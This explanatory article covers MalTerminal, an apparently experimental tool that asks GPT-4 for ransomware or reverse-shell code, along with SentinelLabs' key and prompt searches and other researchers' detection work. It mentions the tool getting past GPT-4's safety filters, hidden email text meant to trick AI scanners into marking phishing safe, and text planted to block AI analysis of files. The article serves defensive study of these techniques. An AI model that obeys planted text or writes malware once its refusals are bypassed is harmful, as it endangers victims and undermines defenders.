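# MalTerminal: the early GPT-4-powered malware found by SentinelLabs in 2025

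## What is MalTerminal, and what does it do?

MalTerminal is a set of seven small files, one Windows program and six Python scripts, built to send requests to GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI. Four of the files belong to a tool that gets malicious code from GPT-4 when run. The other three are copies of a scanner meant to detect malicious code. SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, presented the discovery in September 2025 at LABScon, its invitation-only conference in Scottsdale, Arizona.

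The speakers were Alex Delamotte, a senior threat researcher at SentinelOne, and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an AI research scientist there who had earlier helped OpenAI start testing its models' hacking abilities. They wrote the accompanying report, *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, with Vitaly Kamluk, a malware analyst with more than twenty years in the field. *LABScon25 Replay*, the web page for the recorded talk, calls MalTerminal "potentially the earliest known LLM-enabled malware". SentinelLabs found no evidence that anyone had used it against a real target.

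### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as GPT-4, that produces text or program code in reply to written instructions called prompts. Most people type prompts into a chat window, but a program can also send them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. OpenAI and its competitors charge for these requests, so each one includes an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to bill. If the company cancels the key, requests that use it fail.

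MalTerminal offers two kinds of payload, the part of an attack that does the harm. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for restoring them. A reverse shell lets the attacker give commands to the victim's computer over a connection, and is called "reverse" because the victim's computer opens that connection. Attackers usually use a reverse shell earlier in a crime, to look around and prepare, and ransomware near the end, when they no longer need to stay hidden.

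Security software recognises much known malware by static signatures, which are fixed patterns in a file. A signature drawn from one copy of an ordinary ransomware program can catch other copies. Researchers often find malware samples on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans uploaded files and lets subscribers search them. SentinelLabs found MalTerminal there while searching files for API keys and prompts.

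Static signatures have little to match in MalTerminal because the encryption code is not in the file. GPT-4 writes that code while the program is running. SentinelOne's *LABScon 2025* (2025), a preview of the conference, gives this as the reason static signatures fail against such malware. However, the file does contain the prompt and the API key, which searchers can look for.

### LLM-enabled malware and other criminal uses of language models

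LLM-enabled malware is malware that calls a language model while it runs. Press phrases such as "AI-powered malware" are broader and can cover almost any crime that involves a model. SentinelLabs distinguishes LLM-enabled malware from four other uses of language models, which *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) lists from the company's report.

Some criminals use AI as a lure. They trick victims into installing a fake AI tool that contains ordinary malware, and they may not use a model at all. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes a variant from December 2025 in which attackers had a chat service write installation instructions, then used the service's sharing feature to publish them on the provider's own website. People who followed the instructions installed Amos Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

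Criminals also attack applications that other people have built on language models. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported one such case alongside the MalTerminal story. The security company StrongestLayer had found phishing emails containing text that was hidden from human readers but readable by a defender's AI-based email scanner. The text described the message as a routine invoice notice that the scanner should treat as safe.

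A third use is writing malware with a model's help, usually with a person correcting the result. One example is FunkSec, a ransomware strain. Several researchers have judged that a model generated part of its code, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found seven variants of it on customers' computers, all compiled in the first six days of January 2025. Each variant is a finished program, so any contribution from a model came before the attack, and a signature can match the program as it would match one written by a person. SentinelLabs considers malware of this sort still immature, according to Cybersecurity News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*.

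The report calls the fourth use the "hacking sidekick", a model that helps a human criminal with routine tasks such as writing phishing emails and bits of code. SentinelOne gives the example of a Russian-speaking extortionist going through stolen documents, who might overlook a file named "Fatura" because they don't know the word is Turkish for "invoice", which a model would recognize.

MalTerminal falls outside all four because the program itself sends the request, using a prompt and a key that its author stored in it. SentinelLabs places it in the same class as PromptLock, a proof-of-concept ransomware program (built to show that a technique works, not to attack anyone), and LameHug, which researchers have linked to the Russian hacking group APT28.

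MalTerminal is a borderline member of the class. It produces malware that a model has written at a person's request, which nearly matches the third use, except that the person picks from a menu and never has to write a prompt or open a chat window. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* calls MalTerminal a malware generator, which fits the published facts better than most of the other labels.

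### A run of the program

The person who runs MalTerminal, whom the reports call the operator, chooses between ransomware and a reverse shell when the program displays the two options. MalTerminal then uses a stored key to send GPT-4 a prompt for that kind of code through OpenAI's API, and GPT-4 replies with the code in Python.

The operator can do all of this without knowing how to program or how to persuade a model to write malware. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests, but SentinelOne says MalTerminal "bypassed safety filters", so its author had found some wording that GPT-4 would accept at the time.

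A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so two runs of MalTerminal with the same menu choice can return different programs. Cybersecurity News describes this as the main worry about this whole class of malware, since defenders cannot know in advance what code will arrive. MalTerminal's variation is limited because it always requests one of two well-known kinds of program, and ransomware has to encrypt files however the model writes it.

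The public accounts do not establish that MalTerminal executes the code it receives. The Hacker News, TechRadar and Cybersecurity News all write that it generates code and describe no further step. Paganini seems to distinguish it from PromptLock on this point. In the same article, he writes that PromptLock generates scripts and executes them, but says only that MalTerminal generates ransomware or a reverse shell "on demand".

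Two phrases suggest that MalTerminal may also run the code it generates, though neither is conclusive. Paganini calls some of the accompanying scripts "loaders", a word analysts normally reserve for programs that bring in further code and start it. But the file list in Cybersecurity News describes two of those scripts as malware generators. SentinelOne wrote in December 2025 that the tool got past the filters "to deliver a ransomware payload", which could mean either running the ransomware on a computer or handing the code to the operator. If MalTerminal only hands the code over, the operator still has to get it onto a victim's machine and start it there, which are large parts of a real attack.

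The accounts agree that the operator chooses ransomware or a reverse shell from a menu, and that GPT-4 then writes the code. No published description mentions MalTerminal choosing a victim, inspecting a computer or deciding what to do next. Cybersecurity News writes that LLM-enabled malware can adapt its behaviour to the target's environment. This may be true of other LLM-enabled malware, but the operator's choice is the only input reported for MalTerminal.

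MalTerminal leaves the decision about what to do next to a human, but at least one later program involves AI models in that decision. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which consults four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) before choosing its next action.

### The seven files

SentinelLabs applied the name MalTerminal to the whole suite, though it is also the name of the Windows program. Cybersecurity News reproduces the list of files:

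| File | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal.exe | Attack | Windows program made from a Python script |
| testAPI.py (two files) | Attack | Proof-of-concept malware generators |
| TestMal2.py | Attack | Early version of MalTerminal |
| TestMal3.py | Defence | FalconShield scanner |
| Defe.py (two files) | Defence | FalconShield scanner |

Python programs are usually distributed as readable text and need Python installed to run. MalTerminal's developer used a conversion tool to turn one script into a Windows program that runs without Python installed. The conversion seems to have changed little else, since The Hacker News reports that some of the scripts do exactly what the Windows program does, down to the same two-item menu. The files therefore look like several stages of one small project, with TestMal2.py as an earlier draft and MalTerminal.exe as the packaged version.

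FalconShield, by contrast, is a defensive tool. The user gives it a Python file, which it first checks for certain patterns. It then prompts GPT to judge whether the file is malicious and, if so, to write a "malware analysis" report. Paganini calls the scanners "brittle", and they were not finished products.

FalconShield was a home-made attempt to use a language model to detect malicious Python files. The idea was common among defenders in 2023, when the author probably wrote MalTerminal. In July and August of that year, the security company Check Point's research group tried GPT-4 on malware triage, the first sorting of suspicious files from harmless ones. Its researchers told the model to act as a security analyst and gave it the highlights of a VirusTotal report on a program.

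The scanner reads Python files, the same kind the generator produces, since GPT-4 answers MalTerminal's requests in Python. The file names also connect the two programs, as the malware generator is TestMal2.py and the scanner is TestMal3.py. Most likely, one person or team wrote both to explore what GPT-4 could do for attack and for defense. No report mentions a test of one against the other.

### What the files suggest about the author

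The scanner writes malware analysis reports, which are more obviously useful to a security researcher or a red team (a group that attacks an organisation with its permission to test its defences) than to a criminal. Red Hot Cyber's *First malware with integrated GPT-4 discovered* (2025) rightly treats the scanner as an example of how the same models serve attack and defence, but it is more interesting as a clue to who wrote the malware. File names such as "testAPI" also suggest someone trying out an interface, although plenty of criminals must have test files too.

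In September 2025, SentinelLabs left open the possibility that MalTerminal was a proof of concept or a red-team tool, The Hacker News reported. By December, SentinelOne was calling it a proof of concept outright and wrote that "relics" in it "strongly suggested" the work of a security researcher or company. The December article does not specify the relics, though FalconShield may be one of them, so readers cannot judge how strong this evidence is.

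SentinelLabs has not named a person, company or country as the source of MalTerminal. The Windows program contains the location of the script it came from. This can sometimes identify a developer, because Windows keeps personal files in folders that carry the user's account name. This script was in a folder named "Proj" inside the Public folder, which Windows creates for all users of a computer to share, so its location doesn't include an account name.

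## How did SentinelLabs find it?

SentinelLabs found MalTerminal by searching VirusTotal for API keys and prompts. A program needs both to get code from a commercial language model, and the simplest place for a developer to keep them is in the program itself. A developer can also keep them on a server, so Red Hot Cyber overstates slightly when it calls these traces "unavoidable".

Researchers had searched VirusTotal for secrets before. Help Net Security's *VirusTotal Hacking* describes a project in which researchers bought a one-month licence and found files full of passwords that malware had stolen from its victims. SentinelLabs instead looked for secrets that the malware's author had put in the malware itself.

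### Searching for keys

YARA is a free tool that sorts files by patterns. A YARA rule consists of pieces of text or bytes and a condition, for example that a file must contain at least one of them. Analysts usually take the pieces from malware they have studied, so that the rule will find related files. VirusTotal lets subscribers run a rule on new uploads as they arrive, or on past ones. A search of past uploads, called a retrohunt, can find a file that nobody thought suspicious when it arrived.

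API keys are mostly random characters, but each provider's keys include a constant part that a rule can search for. Anthropic's keys start with a fixed prefix, and OpenAI's contain a constant fragment in Base64, a way of writing data in letters, digits and a few symbols. *LLM Malware In the Wild* (Delamotte, 2025), the abstract for the conference talk, describes a single rule that covers both companies' keys. The team developed the rule over a year.

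Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro call the search a "year-long retrohunt", which could mean that it covered a year of uploads or that it took a year. It returned more than 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys, so some keys must have appeared in more than one file, as would happen with successive versions of one program.

Most of the 7,000 files were harmless programs that developers had released with a key still inside, which is a common mistake. *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps* (2025) reports secrets in 2,124 of 5,000 apps, or 42.5%, but these include keys and access codes for all sorts of online services, and only some would be for language models. A YARA rule cannot tell a careless developer's key from a criminal's, because the two look the same.

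The team narrowed the list partly by focusing on files with several keys. According to Cybersecurity News, the extra keys let the malware switch to another if the provider cancels one. An ordinary app has less need for spares, since a provider has no reason to cancel the key of a customer who follows its rules. But several keys are only weak evidence of bad intent, because a harmless program that lets its user choose between OpenAI and Anthropic might well contain a key for each.

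### Searching for prompts

SentinelLabs also searched for the prompts themselves. Text that a Windows program sends elsewhere often remains readable inside the file, so the researchers extracted this text and looked for passages structured like prompts. Many prompts are recognisable because they give the model a role, describe a task and specify what the answer should look like.

A small language model then scored each prompt for malicious intent. This worked better than a list of suspicious words would have, because a language model can take the whole instruction into account. Harmless and harmful prompts share much of their vocabulary. FalconShield's prompt asks about malicious code in order to detect it, and a request for code that encrypts files could come from a backup program. A small model also needs little compute, which matters with thousands of files to check.

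The prompt search turned up many other tools. Paganini reproduces SentinelLabs's list, which includes:

- an agent that looks up information about people, which most commercial providers forbid
- a program that has a model operate a web browser, possibly to get past checks meant to block bots
- a program that has a model read and control a phone's screen
- an agent for benchmarking red-team work
- a tool for extracting sensitive data that a model has retained from its training
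- one tool that looks for vulnerabilities in code and another that inserts them
- an assistant for penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses) on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools

The researchers also found many imitations of WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals in 2023 as free of the usual restrictions. Other prompts were for breaking into networks or generating shellcode, short pieces of machine code that attackers run after exploiting a flaw.

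Several of these tools have legitimate uses. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems, and a researcher might insert vulnerabilities into code to see whether a scanner detects them. The classifier could identify prompts about hacking, but a prompt alone often doesn't show who wrote it or why. It is also uncertain who wrote MalTerminal and for what purpose.

Delamotte's abstract, written before the conference, makes the finds sound more alarming. It describes "fully-weaponised" programs that used commercial models to write phishing emails, sort victims and generate payloads on victims' computers. The SentinelLabs report, as quoted by Paganini, calls the use of LLM-enabled malware "still limited and largely experimental". The report is the better guide because it came later and fits the list of tools.

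### Which search found MalTerminal?

Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro credit the prompt search and the classifier with finding MalTerminal. Cybersecurity News gives equal credit to the focus on files with several keys, though it does not say how many keys MalTerminal contained. Both accounts could be true because MalTerminal contains both a key and prompts, so either search could have found it. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro's account deserves more weight because they did the work.

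Sources also disagree about whether anyone had noticed the program before. The speakers list MalTerminal among "previously unknown samples", while The Hacker News calls the Windows program "previously reported" without naming an earlier report. Someone had uploaded the file to VirusTotal, but that doesn't mean anyone had recognised what it was.

### An illustration of false alarms

An example with invented numbers, apart from the 7,000 files, shows why the researchers needed good filters. Suppose that 10 of the files are malicious, and that a classifier catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the 6,990 harmless files, or about 70. The analysts then have about 79 files to read, and only about one in nine is malicious.

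The classifier correctly labels 99% of harmless files, but most of its alarms are false because harmless files are so much more common. It is still useful, since a small team can read 79 files by hand but would struggle with 7,000. If the error rate rose to 5%, the classifier would raise about 350 false alarms alongside the same 9 correct ones.

Searching for keys first also reduces false alarms in this example. If the researchers ran the same classifier on a million files of all kinds, a 1% error rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms. After the key search, they could reduce false alarms further by requiring a second warning sign, such as several keys in one file. If only a tenth of the 70 harmless files had several keys, 7 false alarms would remain. However, the researchers would also miss any malware with a single key.

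### What the method misses

SentinelLabs could find only files that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal. If an attacker uses a tool carefully against a few victims, it may never appear there, but researchers and hobbyists upload their experiments freely. The files on VirusTotal therefore don't accurately represent what criminals use.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) shows how large the distortion may be. Its researchers gathered 405 AI-related malware samples from VirusTotal, their company's analysis service and published research. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations of a technique, files companies had used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. However, its records from customers' computers end in June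 2025, so they cannot show whether later malware reached anyone.

The key search also depends on which providers the rule covers. LameHug gets its commands from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, through the model-hosting service Hugging Face. A rule for OpenAI and Anthropic keys alone would not match it. PromptLock runs an OpenAI model locally, so it needs no OpenAI key for the search to find. The prompt search could still find PromptLock if its prompts were readable in the file.

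Neither search would work if the attacker kept both the key and the prompts on a server. The malware would contact that server, which would query the model and return the result. *The Evolving Threat Landscape*, from the data security company Rubrik's research unit, Rubrik Zero Labs, found that malware authors were still storing keys in their programs. Rubrik's researchers would not be surprised to see the model requests move to the attacker's side. They also expect that state-sponsored groups could run their own models, without a commercial provider.

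A file can also contain traces of AI without using AI. Researchers at Akamai, an internet services and security company, were looking for new uses of language models in malware when a file matched several of their YARA rules. They expected another program that has a model write code and then runs it, but the file only imitated traffic to a model's API.

### Other counts of malware that uses models

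Rubrik's researchers report more than 1,000 malicious files on VirusTotal that call the APIs of language-model providers. Some of these files use the model only as a lure. SentinelLabs's count of 7,000 is compatible with Rubrik's because it includes every file with an API key, and most of those files are harmless.

The cases Rubrik describes in detail make more substantial use of models. One is Pandora, a collection of Python attack tools with a built-in chatbot for generating malicious code. It contains an OpenAI key and a function that tries to guess other valid keys. Another program, apparently unfinished, requests new code from Google's Gemini service and runs the reply directly in memory. That makes it more automated than MalTerminal, which is not known to run the code it receives.

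For a broader count, the security company Arctic Wolf used YARA rules to search several malware collections for signs of AI, and found 22,331 matching files between February 2025 and February 2026. About 7% (roughly 1,600 files) contained a language-model key, and about 8% showed signs of calling a model at run time. The total is much larger than the number of LLM-enabled programs because the rules also matched malware that was only written with a model's help.

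Much of the run-time use that Arctic Wolf observed was basic, such as having a model choose names or write messages. A program like that might lose little if the model became unavailable, but MalTerminal would have no ransomware or reverse shell. The number of files that call a model is therefore a poor measure of how many depend on one.

### CAIRN, a broader search

Cisco's security research group, Talos, released an open-source toolkit called CAIRN in September 2026. In *Introducing CAIRN*, Fetterman (2026) describes a search for "cognitive artifacts", his term for the traces that AI leaves in malware. These include keys, prompts, the internet addresses of model providers, and text intended to mislead an AI system that inspects the file.

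CAIRN searches metadata, which is information that others have already recorded about a file. This includes text extracted from the file, the names that antivirus products have given it, and records of what it did in a sandbox (an isolated computer for running suspicious programs). Analysts don't have to download or run the malware, so the search is safer and can cover many files quickly. The sandbox records can also show that a program contacted a model provider even when the provider's address was not visible in the file.

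The toolkit has up to 24 filters for collecting files worth a closer look. One searches for the addresses of providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so it can find programs that contain no API key. Another searches for software that runs models on the user's own computer, which helps find programs like PromptLock. A third looks for instructions that let a model operate other programs, but only where they appear alongside terms associated with attacks.

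CAIRN then runs YARA rules on the collected files and sorts the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | The file contains traces of AI, such as a provider's address |
| 2 | A combination of traces suggests that the program uses AI in its operation |
| 3 | The file matches confirmed features of a named malware family |

A harmless app with a forgotten key would normally stay in the first tier, where nearly all of SentinelLabs's 7,000 files would probably belong. The third tier is useful only after someone has studied a malware family and identified its features, so a new program like MalTerminal could not go past the second tier until an analyst had examined it.

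CAIRN can also connect files that share features, such as the account that uploaded them or the AI provider they use. Markovic (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* that Talos followed such connections from a piece of text meant to stop AI systems from analysing a file to a named red-team instructor. The same technique appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in an attack.

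Metadata can show that a program contains the parts needed to use a model, but not that those parts work together. According to the notes to *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, a Beers with Talos podcast episode about CAIRN, establishing whether the AI in a piece of malware works "takes rather more investigation". For example, Fetterman (2026) explains in *The Closed Quorum* that the public version of CLOSEDQUORUM, the first find that Talos published, contained only placeholder keys, so his team worked out its design from the code without seeing a complete run.

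## How old is it, was it the first, and was it ever used?

MalTerminal most likely dates from 2023, although the published evidence does not prove it. It was not the first program to get malicious code from a language model while running, because a security company had demonstrated one by March 2023. It may be the oldest such program that researchers have found in a file collection. Nobody has reported an attack involving it.

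### The argument about its age

SentinelLabs dates MalTerminal by how it contacts GPT-4. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as writing that it contained "an OpenAI chat completions API endpoint that was deprecated in early November 2023". This endpoint is the address to which a program sends a conversation to receive the model's next reply. The researchers infer that the author probably wrote MalTerminal before the endpoint was deprecated.

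OpenAI's records don't show that it deprecated the chat completions endpoint. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of what it is retiring, has one entry for November 2023. That entry, dated the 6th, covers two versions of GPT-3.5, an older model, and no endpoints. The same list recommends chat completions as the replacement for an endpoint that closed in January 2024. OpenAI also announced new features for chat completions on 6 November 2023. In November 2026, the endpoint was still not on the list of those due to close.

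The researchers were probably referring to a change in OpenAI's Python library, which programmers use to send requests to the company's models. OpenAI released a rewritten version on 6 November 2023, and the old command for requesting a chat completion does not work in it. According to Microsoft's *Migrating to the OpenAI Python API library 1.x*, the usual installation command fetched the new version from that day, and programmers had to revise code written for the old one. This explanation fits the date and the mention of chat completions, but SentinelLabs has not confirmed it.

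Another possible explanation is an optional chat completions setting that OpenAI replaced at about the same time. The setting let a model call functions in the customer's own software. A program that only asks GPT-4 for code doesn't need it, so the library is the more likely explanation.

Some press coverage made the dating sound firmer than it was. SentinelLabs had used the words "suggesting" and "likely", but TechRadar reported that the endpoint "was killed off" in late 2023 and that MalTerminal "must be older than that". OpenAI calls a product "deprecated" once it has announced its retirement, and customers can keep using it until the shutdown date.

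### The earliest and latest possible dates

MalTerminal's earliest possible date is March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and introduced chat completions. Developers at first had to request access to the model. On 6 July, OpenAI opened it to all existing customers with a record of successful payments and promised new customers access by the end of the month (*GPT-4 API general availability*). MalTerminal's author could therefore have started in March with early access, or in July without it. If SentinelLabs is right about the latest date, the author most likely worked on it between July and early November.

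The latest date is much less certain, because people went on writing old-style code after the library changed. In *Getting API error while running a project. details mentioned*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer asks about a failed program that uses the old command to call GPT-4o mini, a model from July 2024. An analyst who dated the program by that command alone would place it at least eight months too early.

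Another forum post, *Error*, involves both the old command and GPT-4. The user's program failed with a recent version of the library but seemed to work after the user went back to an old one. Someone replied that the user had found an obsolete code example. Anyone who copied such an example in 2024 could have produced a program that looked like it was from 2023.

Language models can also reproduce old code. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched on the day of the library change, had a knowledge cutoff of April 2023, so a person who asked it in 2024 for a program that calls OpenAI's API would probably have received the old command. MalTerminal's author was interested in having GPT-4 write code and may have used it to write parts of MalTerminal.

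A date in 2023 is still the best guess. Someone starting later would normally have installed the new library, seen the old command fail and had to fix it. The use of GPT-4 is another small clue, because from November 2023 developers could choose GPT-4 Turbo, which cost a third as much for input and half as much for output. However, the saving on a few test runs would have been tiny, and the press accounts may be using "GPT-4" to include GPT-4 Turbo.

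### Records that could settle the date

VirusTotal records when it first receives a file. An upload before November 2023 would confirm SentinelLabs' estimate that the malware was written before then, while a later one would show only that the file existed by the upload date. Neither Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro nor the press accounts give that date. If their "year-long retrohunt" covered a single year of uploads, the files probably reached VirusTotal in 2024 or 2025, months or more after SentinelLabs thinks they were written.

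The Windows program may also contain a clue to its age. Tools that turn a Python script into a Windows program usually include the libraries the script needs. The version of OpenAI's library would then give the earliest date someone could have built that copy, though the real date could be later because developers can use an old library in a new program.

OpenAI could add the most evidence, because it may still have records of when the customer created the stored API key and when requests to GPT-4 arrived. A burst of requests in the autumn of 2023 would support the early date and show that someone had run the program, but it would not show what that person did with the replies.

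### Was it the first?

The security company HYAS (2023) announced a program called BlackMamba on 7 March 2023, a week before OpenAI released GPT-4. BlackMamba is therefore older than any program built on public access to GPT-4, whatever MalTerminal's exact date. HYAS built it as a proof-of-concept keylogger, which records what a person types to steal passwords and other secrets.

BlackMamba starts as a harmless program with no keylogger in it. When it runs, it requests the keylogger code from an OpenAI model, then executes the reply in memory without saving it as a file. eSecurity Planet's *BlackMamba PoC Malware Uses AI to Avoid Detection* quotes Jeff Sims, the HYAS engineer who described the project, as saying that it generates the keylogger again each time it runs. BlackMamba is thus more automated than MalTerminal is known to be.

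In August 2023, Mika Beckerich, Laura Plein and Sergio Coronado presented another demonstration, RatGPT, in which ChatGPT uses plugins to relay commands between an attacker and a victim's computer. Because the model mainly passes messages along, RatGPT is less like MalTerminal than BlackMamba is. RatGPT appeared when MalTerminal's author was probably at work, so nobody can say which came first. *Unpacking Agentic AI Malware* (Wüest, 2025) lists BlackMamba, LLMorph III and ChattyCaty as examples of malware whose code changes from one copy to the next.

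SentinelLabs could not exclude BlackMamba merely for being a demonstration, because it counts PromptLock, an academic demonstration, as LLM-enabled malware. The better distinction is that HYAS made BlackMamba and announced it, whereas MalTerminal's author made no known announcement and SentinelLabs had to find the files. The researchers' phrase, "the earliest finding of an LLM-enabled malware", can be read to mean the earliest such malware that researchers discovered without an announcement from its maker. Press reports that shortened the phrase to the earliest known malware of its kind lost this distinction.

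Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, called another malware program, LameHug, the "first known" malware with a language model built into its method of attack. Simonovich wrote this two months before SentinelLabs presented MalTerminal, so could not have considered it. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, discovered LameHug on 10 July 2025 and reported it publicly a week later. The attackers had sent it to Ukrainian government officials in phishing emails.

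Markovic had less excuse for calling LameHug "the earliest known sample of AI-integrated malware" in a September 2026 article on Talos's research, because MalTerminal had been public for a year by then. The description is correct only if it refers to malware used in attacks. He may have meant that, since he mentions in the same sentence that CERT-UA found LameHug in the wild (in use against real targets). Wüest more precisely calls LameHug the "first in the wild".

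The claims are compatible once they are separated:

| Kind of "first" | Program | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Published demonstration | BlackMamba, or something older | March 2023 |
| Sample found in a file collection | MalTerminal | Probably written in 2023, announced in September 2025 |
| Known use against victims | LameHug | July 2025 |

MalTerminal's place in the table is the least certain, because its date is uncertain and a researcher could displace it by finding an older file on VirusTotal. Someone could also discover an attack earlier than LameHug's, but CERT-UA's report would still establish when LameHug was in use.

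### Was it ever used?

SentinelLabs found no evidence that anyone had deployed MalTerminal, and suggested it might be a proof of concept or a red-team tool. A red team might use it to test whether a company's security software would stop previously unseen ransomware.

A red-team origin would not rule out criminal use. Unit 42 found Splinter, a red-team tool, on its customers' systems and warned that criminals sometimes get hold of such tools. MalTerminal was on VirusTotal, where subscribers can download files, so other people could have obtained it along with its author's API key. They could then have run the program at the account holder's expense until OpenAI cancelled the key.

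The menu is the best clue to how the author meant people to run MalTerminal. The person at the keyboard chooses between ransomware and a reverse shell, which makes sense on the operator's own computer or in a demonstration, but not on a victim's computer. This suggests that the author didn't design this version to spread to victims, though a criminal could still have used it to prepare an attack.

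The FalconShield scanner and, more weakly, the test-like file names also suggest that MalTerminal was an experiment. The simpler explanation for the scanner is that someone was exploring both attack and defence, though a criminal could have wanted it to check whether GPT-4 would recognise the generated code as malicious.

According to Wüest, LameHug came with 283 API keys, so its operators could keep using it after losing many of them. It also collected documents and sent them to the attackers without waiting for anyone to choose from a menu. By contrast, no published description of MalTerminal mentions a way to reach victims or to collect stolen data or a ransom.

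No attacks using MalTerminal are known, but someone could have used it without investigators noticing. If a criminal ran MalTerminal on their own computer and sent only the resulting ransomware to a victim, investigators would find a Python program that encrypts files. They would have no reason to connect it with MalTerminal, or perhaps even with GPT-4, and in 2023 few would have been looking for a connection. OpenAI's records might show the requests, but the company has not published any.

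Most files of this sort never reach a victim, which is a better reason to doubt that anyone used MalTerminal than the lack of known cases. Only 3% of the samples in Unit 42's survey had appeared on customers' computers. If MalTerminal began with the same 3% chance of having been used, and researchers would have noticed one in five cases of real use, then finding no such case lowers the chance only to about 2.4%. The 3% is a rough guide, since it comes from one company's customers and would not count a generator that stayed on the attacker's computer.

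Recorded Future's *AI Malware* reaches a similar judgement about MalTerminal's maturity, calling it "an early malware prototype" and giving it the lowest of five ratings, "Experimenting". Confusingly, the entry appears under the heading "What we see in the wild", along with other cases from public reports and research.

### Exaggeration in the press

Nobody has identified any ransomware from MalTerminal outside a researcher's hands, but several accounts presented it as an active threat. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* implies large-scale production in its title. It also claims that MalTerminal, unlike the academic PromptLock, shows adversaries experimenting "in real-world contexts". SentinelLabs had found MalTerminal in a file collection and thought it might be a demonstration, as PromptLock was.

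TechRadar's headline began "Hackers are using GPT-4", although its article acknowledged that there was no evidence MalTerminal had ever been deployed. The present tense was misleading because the program was probably about two years old. "Hackers" was also a guess, since SentinelLabs had not identified who wrote it.

Aviatrix, a cloud security company, credited MalTerminal with abilities that SentinelLabs had not reported. According to its summary, the program writes messages to trick people and helps attackers move automatically from one computer to another.

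SentinelOne's own publicity may have encouraged such readings. The company titled the conference talk *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, which suits LameHug but not MalTerminal. It also wrote that language models in malware mark "a qualitative shift in adversary tradecraft", a claim that MalTerminal hardly supports, since no adversary has been linked to it.

MalTerminal is unlikely to work now in the form SentinelLabs found. OpenAI scheduled the standard GPT-4 model to shut down on 23 October 2026, so even an operator with a valid key would have to change the program to request a newer model.

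## Does malware that calls a language model change the work of defenders?

Malware that calls a language model makes static signatures less useful, but it also needs a key, a prompt and a connection to the model, and defenders can look for each of these. Security software that monitors what programs do should still detect much of this malware, because a program has to open files to steal or encrypt them, whether a person or a model wrote its code. Researchers have had very few real attacks to test this on.

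### The argument that it does

MalTerminal's encryption code is not in its file and may differ on each run, so Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLabs conclude that traditional signatures fail against such code.

Network traffic is also harder to judge. Ordinary malware often receives commands from a server that the attacker controls, and defenders can block that server once they know its address. MalTerminal connects to OpenAI, as many legitimate programs do. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes an even better disguised copy of LameHug. It poses as an image generator and produces real images through Hugging Face while another part of the program runs the malicious queries. The fake model traffic that Akamai found suggests that some attackers want this disguise even when their malware doesn't call a model.

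Red Hot Cyber adds that the technique affects attribution, which means identifying who is behind an attack. Investigators often connect attacks through shared servers or reused code, and they may find less of both with malware like MalTerminal.

Signatures still work on the MalTerminal file itself, which stays the same from run to run. But if the operator runs it on their own computer and sends a victim only the ransomware it generates, neither the file nor its traffic to OpenAI appears on the victim's computer. Security software there has to detect a ransomware program that nobody has seen before. Defenders faced that problem long before language models, because malware authors have tools that disguise or rewrite each copy of a program.

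*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) measured how much model-written code varies. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, repeatedly write a program that finds files, encrypts them and sends them out. The versions differed in structure even when the researchers did not ask for variety. When they did, software that groups similar programs left at least 88% of the versions ungrouped for three of the program's four parts.

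Yet a single static signature matched every version. The model rewrote the code inside each part but didn't change how the parts connected. The researchers had specified those parts themselves, so the result may not hold for other malware, but it shows that code can vary a great deal and still contain something a signature can match. Defenders who have a copy of MalTerminal also have its prompt, so they could generate many versions of the ransomware and look for features common to all of them.

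### Keys and prompts as weaknesses

OpenAI can disable MalTerminal by cancelling its API key, and a company that doesn't use OpenAI's services can block them on its network. However, blocking helps only if MalTerminal runs inside that network, and cancelling the key doesn't stop ransomware that GPT-4 has already written.

Keys for AI services that end up on VirusTotal seem to stop working eventually. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a search that found 647 different keys in files there. The researchers checked whether each provider still accepted them, and about 99.5% no longer worked. The three that still worked were all Google Gemini keys from recent uploads.

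Fishbein infers that providers search VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them. Some keys probably also stopped working because developers had replaced them, since many of the files were old. Most of the files were Android apps with keys left in by mistake, so the figure does not show how quickly a provider cancels a criminal's key. But MalTerminal's key was also in a file on VirusTotal, so it probably no longer works.

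Stored prompts also help defenders by describing in plain language what a program does, which analysts normally have to work out by studying its code or running it. LameHug stored its prompts in Base64, an encoding anyone can reverse. Simonovich recovered instructions to collect details of the computer and copy the user's documents.

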